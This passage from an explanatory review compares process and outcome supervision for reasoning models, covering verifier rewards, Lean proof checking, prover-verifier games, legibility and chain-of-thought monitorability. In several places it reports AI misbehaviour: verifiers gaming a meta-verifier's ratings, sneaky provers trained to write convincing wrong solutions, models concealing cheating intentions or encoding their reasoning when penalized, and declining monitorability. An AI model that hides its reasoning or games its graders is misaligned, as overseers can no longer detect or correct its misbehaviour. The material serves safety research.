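Under this reward, a verifier that grades a bad proof 0 gets full credit even if the errors it lists are imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's reports as well, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those ratings to check whether the listed errors exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. Some of that rise could come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better reports.

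The prover then learned from the verifier's grades. It writes a proof followed by a critique of that proof, including a grade. If s is the verifier's grade, s′ the prover's own grade and m the rating of its critique, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The table gives the highest possible reward in each case, with m = 1.

| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Highest reward |
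|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for bluffing, and the highest reward for finding and fixing the error. This addresses a common fault, since Dekoninck and colleagues found that models admitted they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 failed attempts.

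As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any errors it reported. A proof got a low grade if the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports of serious errors, and a grade of 1 if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

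Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques, and then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't train a matching model on final answers alone, so the results don't give a value for T. They show that a strong policy can be trained with a learned judge of reasoning, which DeepSeek's earlier experience with PRMs had put in doubt.

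### Whether one grade counts as process supervision

The prover in *DeepSeekMath-V2* gets a single verdict on its reasoning rather than a reward for each step. One fatal error in a 40-step proof lowers the reward for all 40 steps equally, so the method lacks the credit-assignment advantage that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI claimed for step labels. They classed their own whole-solution labels, which also gave one verdict on the reasoning, as outcome supervision.

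The safety argument for process supervision applies much better. The reward depends on whether a judge trained by experts accepts the reasoning, and a right conclusion reached by luck gets no reward. The critique must also identify particular errors. These grades are therefore closer to process supervision in what a model learns to do, but closer to outcome supervision in how quickly it learns. The same is true of the rubric rewards. Both methods support checking the reasoning where a right conclusion proves little about it, but neither shows that each step needs its own reward.

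### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker removes much of this distinction. In Lean, one of the most widely used checkers, a theorem is a precise statement written in code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that a user usually builds a proof from commands called tactics, which transform the remaining goals until none are left. Lean turns the tactics into a complete formal proof, which a small trusted program called the kernel then checks.

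If a formal version of solution B claimed that 120 − 72 = 58, Lean would reject it, whatever the last line said. A proof passes only if every step is valid. In the theorem by Wen and colleagues, this means α is 1, because sound proofs always pass, and β is 0, because flawed ones never do. A single pass-or-fail reward, which *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes as typical in training for theorem proving, therefore verifies all the steps without anyone labelling them.

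Human review is far slower. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a 2026 test for which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. That was quick compared with the half a year or more it takes to review a typical mathematical proof, and some of the grades were still borderline.

In 2025, AI systems still proved fewer problems in Lean, which checks proofs with certainty, than in ordinary language. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of undergraduate competition problems in ordinary language, while the best formal model they considered proved less than 19%. A more elaborate formal system, which could use many rounds of attempts, reached 50% on the full benchmark.

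Lean's guarantee covers only the formal proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In the pencil problem, Lean could confirm that (120 − 72) / 2 + 10 = 34, but not that this is the right calculation for the story. Lean also doesn't check informal reasoning that a model writes before the proof. And because Lean checks proofs the same way regardless of how a developer trained the model, a proof that passes isn't in itself evidence for either kind of supervision.

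A pass-or-fail result also leaves the credit-assignment problem unsolved, because a long proof with one bad step gets the same reward as nonsense. But Lean can also check individual tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) added rewards for tactics to the reward for the whole proof, and reports consistent improvements on two benchmarks. This is unusually clear evidence for step rewards. The whole-proof check already rejected any proof with a bad step, so the gain probably came from knowing which steps were at fault. However, the tactic scores needed some adjustment for different models and datasets, and the paper doesn't compare them with a learned PRM.

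Researchers are also trying to apply this kind of checking to ordinary mathematical writing. *ProofGap* (2026) turns individual steps from natural-language solutions into small theorems for a model to prove in Lean. If models become good at proving these theorems, a developer could check the steps of an informal solution without a learned judge, provided that each theorem has the same meaning as the original step.

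## Whether rewarding steps makes reasoning easier to follow

In 2023 OpenAI claimed that process supervision improves a model's answers and produces reasoning that people endorse and can follow. Lightman and colleagues measured only the answers. The claim about reasoning needs a separate test, because valid reasoning can be hard to read, as many Lean proofs are. Researchers have since measured how easy reasoning is to follow and how much capability models lose when it is made easier, but mostly without using step labels.

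### Correct, legible and faithful steps

A correct step can be hard to read, and even a correct, readable step may not show how the model reached its answer. Solution B to the pencil problem is easy to read but contains two false steps. A solution that gets from 120 to 34 in one line of dense shorthand may be correct, but few pupils could follow it. A model that had memorized the answer from its pretraining text could write out solution C afterwards, and every step would be correct and easy to read, but none would have produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

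A PRM rewards only what its labels measure. OpenAI's labellers were supposed to reject steps they couldn't easily verify, so their labels cover correctness and, to some extent, legibility. The automatic labels in *Math-Shepherd* record only whether another model can get from a step to the right answer, however hard the step is to read. Neither kind of label covers faithfulness, because both are based on the text and not the computation behind it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that measuring faithfulness directly would require being able to interpret that computation.

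### A reward for keeping to one language

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, partly because it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it therefore added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the target language is English and 150 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.75. DeepSeek adds this directly to the other rewards. This reward covers only one aspect of legibility, since solution B and nonsense written entirely in English would both get the full reward.

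DeepSeek tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from R1's solutions. The model's language mixing stayed stable with the language reward but increased throughout training without it. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, accuracy with the reward was comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. The supplement plots the scores without giving exact figures, so the loss in programming could be partly chance.

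R1's results don't clearly show how much readability reduces capability, either. An early version, trained to imitate a few thousand readable examples but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, but on the Chinese olympiad it scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. R1 had also been through several further stages of training, so readability alone can't explain these differences.

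### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested more directly whether legibility reduces capability. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Both were related to GPT-4, but the verifier in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers.

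Each round of the game starts by training a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trains against that verifier in two roles, assigned at random in the prompt. Its task is to write solutions that the verifier scores highly, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The next round's verifier trains on these solutions too, so it is less likely to give similar incorrect solutions high scores.

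Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for that batch of solutions. The prover's reward is

- v, if v is positive and the solution suits the role
- −v, if v is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if v is zero or negative

In the helpful role, a correct solution with v = 2 earns 2 and an incorrect one with v = 2 loses 2. A correct solution with v = −0.5 also loses 1, so the prover has to convince the verifier as well as get the answer right. "Correct" refers only to the final answer, so solution B could still earn a high reward if the verifier missed its mistakes.

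*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner et al., OpenAI, 2024) compared this method with training on correct answers alone. Answer-only training gave the highest accuracy, but the prover began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

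The game raised accuracy about half as much as answer-only training did. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax, citing Leike. For example, if answer-only training raised accuracy by 20 points, the game would raise it by about 10, for a legibility tax of about 10 points. By the end of the game, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those it wrote before training.

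That may overstate how much accuracy a model loses by being legible. The time limit penalizes long solutions even when they are clear, since reading three solutions to a problem takes longer than reading one. Kirchner and colleagues also note that they could have stopped answer-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more legible. They suggest another option, which is to let one model reason without having to be legible and have a second turn the result into a readable justification. This could avoid much of the loss in accuracy, but the justification wouldn't necessarily show how the first model reached its answer.

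The method was also sensitive to the verifier's size. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to follow. Training became unstable when the verifier was about 10,000 times smaller than the prover. Another version rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right. A pilot study found no significant change in how well people could check those solutions, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws.

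This experiment used no step labels. The verifier learned from final answers and gave each solution a single score. The result therefore shows that a developer can improve legibility with outcome labels, but not how much capability a model would lose by becoming more legible under process supervision, where the labels might reward readable steps directly.

### When rewarding the reasoning makes it less informative

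Developers also read a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Reasoning is monitorable if a person or another model can detect misbehaviour by reading it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that penalizing bad intentions in the reasoning can teach a model to hide them instead of changing its behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) repeats this warning and cites work by Skaf and colleagues on models that learn to encode their reasoning under process supervision.

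The pencil problem is a harmless example. Suppose a policy remembers the answer and writes "I have seen this problem before, and the answer is 34". A labeller would probably reject that step because it proves nothing. The policy might learn to do the calculation, or it might learn to write solution C while still relying on its memory. In the second case, its reasoning would look better, but the reader would learn less from it about where the answer came from.

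One way to avoid this is to leave the reasoning unrewarded. The performance a developer gives up by doing so is called the monitorability tax. The legibility tax, by contrast, is the performance lost by rewarding reasoning for being easy to check.

The monitorability tax is closely related to T. If process supervision raises accuracy by 5 points at an equal budget, T is −5, and a developer who leaves the reasoning unrewarded gives up those 5 points. The better OpenAI's capability claim holds up, the more accuracy the developer loses this way. If T is zero or positive, the developer loses none.

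OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability tax" for a different trade-off. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be easier to monitor and about as capable, but it either needs more compute to run or is slightly less capable.

### Where the 2023 and 2025 recommendations conflict

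Bowen Baker co-wrote both *Let's Verify Step by Step* and the 2025 paper on monitoring. The earlier paper favours rewarding a chain of thought that people endorse, while the later one favours keeping strong rewards away from the reasoning that a monitor reads. These recommendations conflict when a developer uses a PRM to train the policy and also monitors the same reasoning for misbehaviour.

A policy can't learn to write for the process reward model (PRM) in reranking, the only use that Lightman and colleagues tested, because reranking never changes the policy. Scoring a chain of thought after training to look for mistakes or bad intentions also avoids this problem, as long as the developer doesn't use the scores as rewards.

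A possible compromise for policy training is to reward the steps of the final written solution but not the draft reasoning that precedes it. The solutions in OpenAI's 2023 experiment had no separate draft, but current reasoning models usually write one. This approach may not fully protect the draft, however. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several suspected causes of less informative reasoning. One is that the same model writes both the draft and the rewarded output, so training on the output can change the draft too. Another is a reward that doesn't measure what the developer wanted, which can make the reasoning less informative even if no one grades it.

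The kind of step reward probably matters too. A model penalized for bad arithmetic can avoid the penalty by calculating correctly, while one penalized for admitting to cheating can avoid it by not admitting it. Step labels in mathematics therefore seem less likely to cause concealment than penalties for bad intentions. But this is only an argument from incentives, and a model that has memorized answers may be an exception even in mathematics.

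### What developers do about rewarding reasoning

DeepSeek applied some of R1's rewards directly to its reasoning. The language reward applied to the chain of thought itself, and the safety reward covered the whole response, including the chain of thought. The helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning.

OpenAI wants models to be able to think privately in their chain of thought without being punished for it, and its policy is not to grade the chain of thought when training reasoning models. It later discovered that it had accidentally graded it in some training runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but found no clear loss of monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident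 would otherwise have caused.

A policy like OpenAI's may be hard to maintain if it becomes expensive. Davies and Bearman think most leading developers value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to pay for it without knowing that its competitors will too. Leike described the same competitive problem for alignment taxes in general. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite reporting that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

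### How legible current reasoning is

By the simplest measure, reasoning models trained largely on outcomes produce very legible reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the person who asked the question could read and follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer). They included only chains of thought that led to correct answers on difficult questions, where a model is more likely to need its written reasoning. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

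| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. Those that lost marks were usually repetitive or convoluted, and R1 still switched to Chinese occasionally. These results don't fit well with the unintelligible solutions that Kirchner and colleagues got from answer-only training. The difference may come from the models, the training or how legibility was measured. A capable model such as Gemini can probably follow text that a person would struggle to check in 45 seconds.

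The scale also doesn't penalize length or measure whether the reasoning is correct, so confused reasoning can get full marks if a reader can follow it. *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) reports a user study in which people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, when they saw it as an interactive diagram instead of raw text. Better presentation can therefore make reasoning easier to follow without changing the training rewards.

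Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a stricter test. They cut a strong model's reasoning off at many points and had two small models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, continue from each cut. The score, which they call transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the cuts. For example, if there are five evenly spaced cuts and a small model can solve the problem from the third onwards, the reasoning scores 3/5, or 0.6. If everything useful is in the last line, it scores only 0.2.

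They tested 84,396 chains of thought that 12 open models wrote for competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. These are the accuracy and transfer-utility rank of some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62 | 12 |
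| OpenReasoning 32B | 58 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 |

GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and had a nearly perfect legibility score in DeepMind's test, but its reasoning was among the least useful to weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and this usefulness, which they call transfer utility, and −0.37 after accounting for length. This is limited evidence of a general trade-off because the data come from only 12 models, and the rank correlation between their overall accuracy and transfer utility is only about −0.17. Kimi and R1 also did well on both measures, so a model can be highly accurate without its reasoning being less useful to weaker models.

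In mathematics, when a weak model checked a solution and flagged it as wrong, it was more often right if the solution came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was about 0.9. In graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after accounting for length, probably because the checkers lacked the facts they needed.

Roytburg and colleagues scored the same reasoning with a Qwen PRM. Its average step score barely correlated with transfer utility, at +0.02 over all the reasoning they scored and −0.05 on problems that every model had solved. This PRM therefore doesn't seem to reward the kind of legibility that helps weaker models. But a correlation among existing solutions can't show how a policy would adapt to training on the PRM, so that training could still make reasoning more or less legible. A PRM trained only on OpenAI's labels, which took ease of verification into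 account, might behave differently.

### Legible reasoning that reveals less

Reasoning can stay readable while becoming less informative about what a model is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, tested whether a monitor could predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint or cheated. In 13 evaluations covering two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little, though two runs can't rule out a decline with more training.

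The early rise doesn't always occur. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that it depends heavily on the training data, especially its diversity. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, with models hiding their reasoning in some experiments and remaining legible under direct pressure in others. Yu and colleagues found that outcome training made reasoning less useful to a second model in 17 of 40 tasks, which suggests that the effect also depends on the task.

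Some researchers doubt that outcome rewards encourage faithful reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning might encourage it, but that "the chances are not very high" (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2026). An outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it encourages a model to write text that helps it reach that answer, but not necessarily an honest account of its reasoning.

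The newest models have made the difference between legibility and monitorability more important. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but that its chain of thought is still legible and informative. A PRM can make a model's written steps clearer, but it can't score reasoning the model does internally.

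These reports don't show that outcome rewards caused the decline, because the models also differ from their predecessors in size and perhaps in architecture. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several competing developers, including Baker, had already called monitorability a "fragile" opportunity.

### Accuracy and legibility in the same experiment

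For the 2023 claim of a negative alignment tax to hold in full, step rewards would have to make a model more accurate and its reasoning easier to follow than outcome rewards do. Four experiments measured both accuracy and some form of readability or coherence. The table compares each result with training on answers alone.

| Experiment | What the researchers added | Accuracy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
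| Kirchner and colleagues | a score from a weak verifier | about half the gain | easier for people to check |
| DeepSeek, 7B | a reward for one language | about equal in mathematics, slightly lower in programming | less mixing of languages |
| Yu and colleagues | 64 worked explanations before outcome training | higher | much easier for a second model to use |
| Palandye and colleagues, 0.5B | matched steps, 90% weight | 61.1% against 53.8% | well formed in 60% of solutions against 40% |

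Accuracy and clearer reasoning can therefore improve together, at least for small models. Yu and colleagues achieved this through imitation before training, not by rewarding steps. Palandye and colleagues did reward steps, but they measured whether the reasoning was logically well formed, which is closer to correctness than to legibility. Their model did worse on that measure when they rewarded steps alone.

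Only Kirchner and colleagues had people check the solutions, and their method made reasoning easier to follow but reduced accuracy. None of the four experiments trained a policy on human step labels, so the legibility part of OpenAI's claim remains untested in the form OpenAI proposed.
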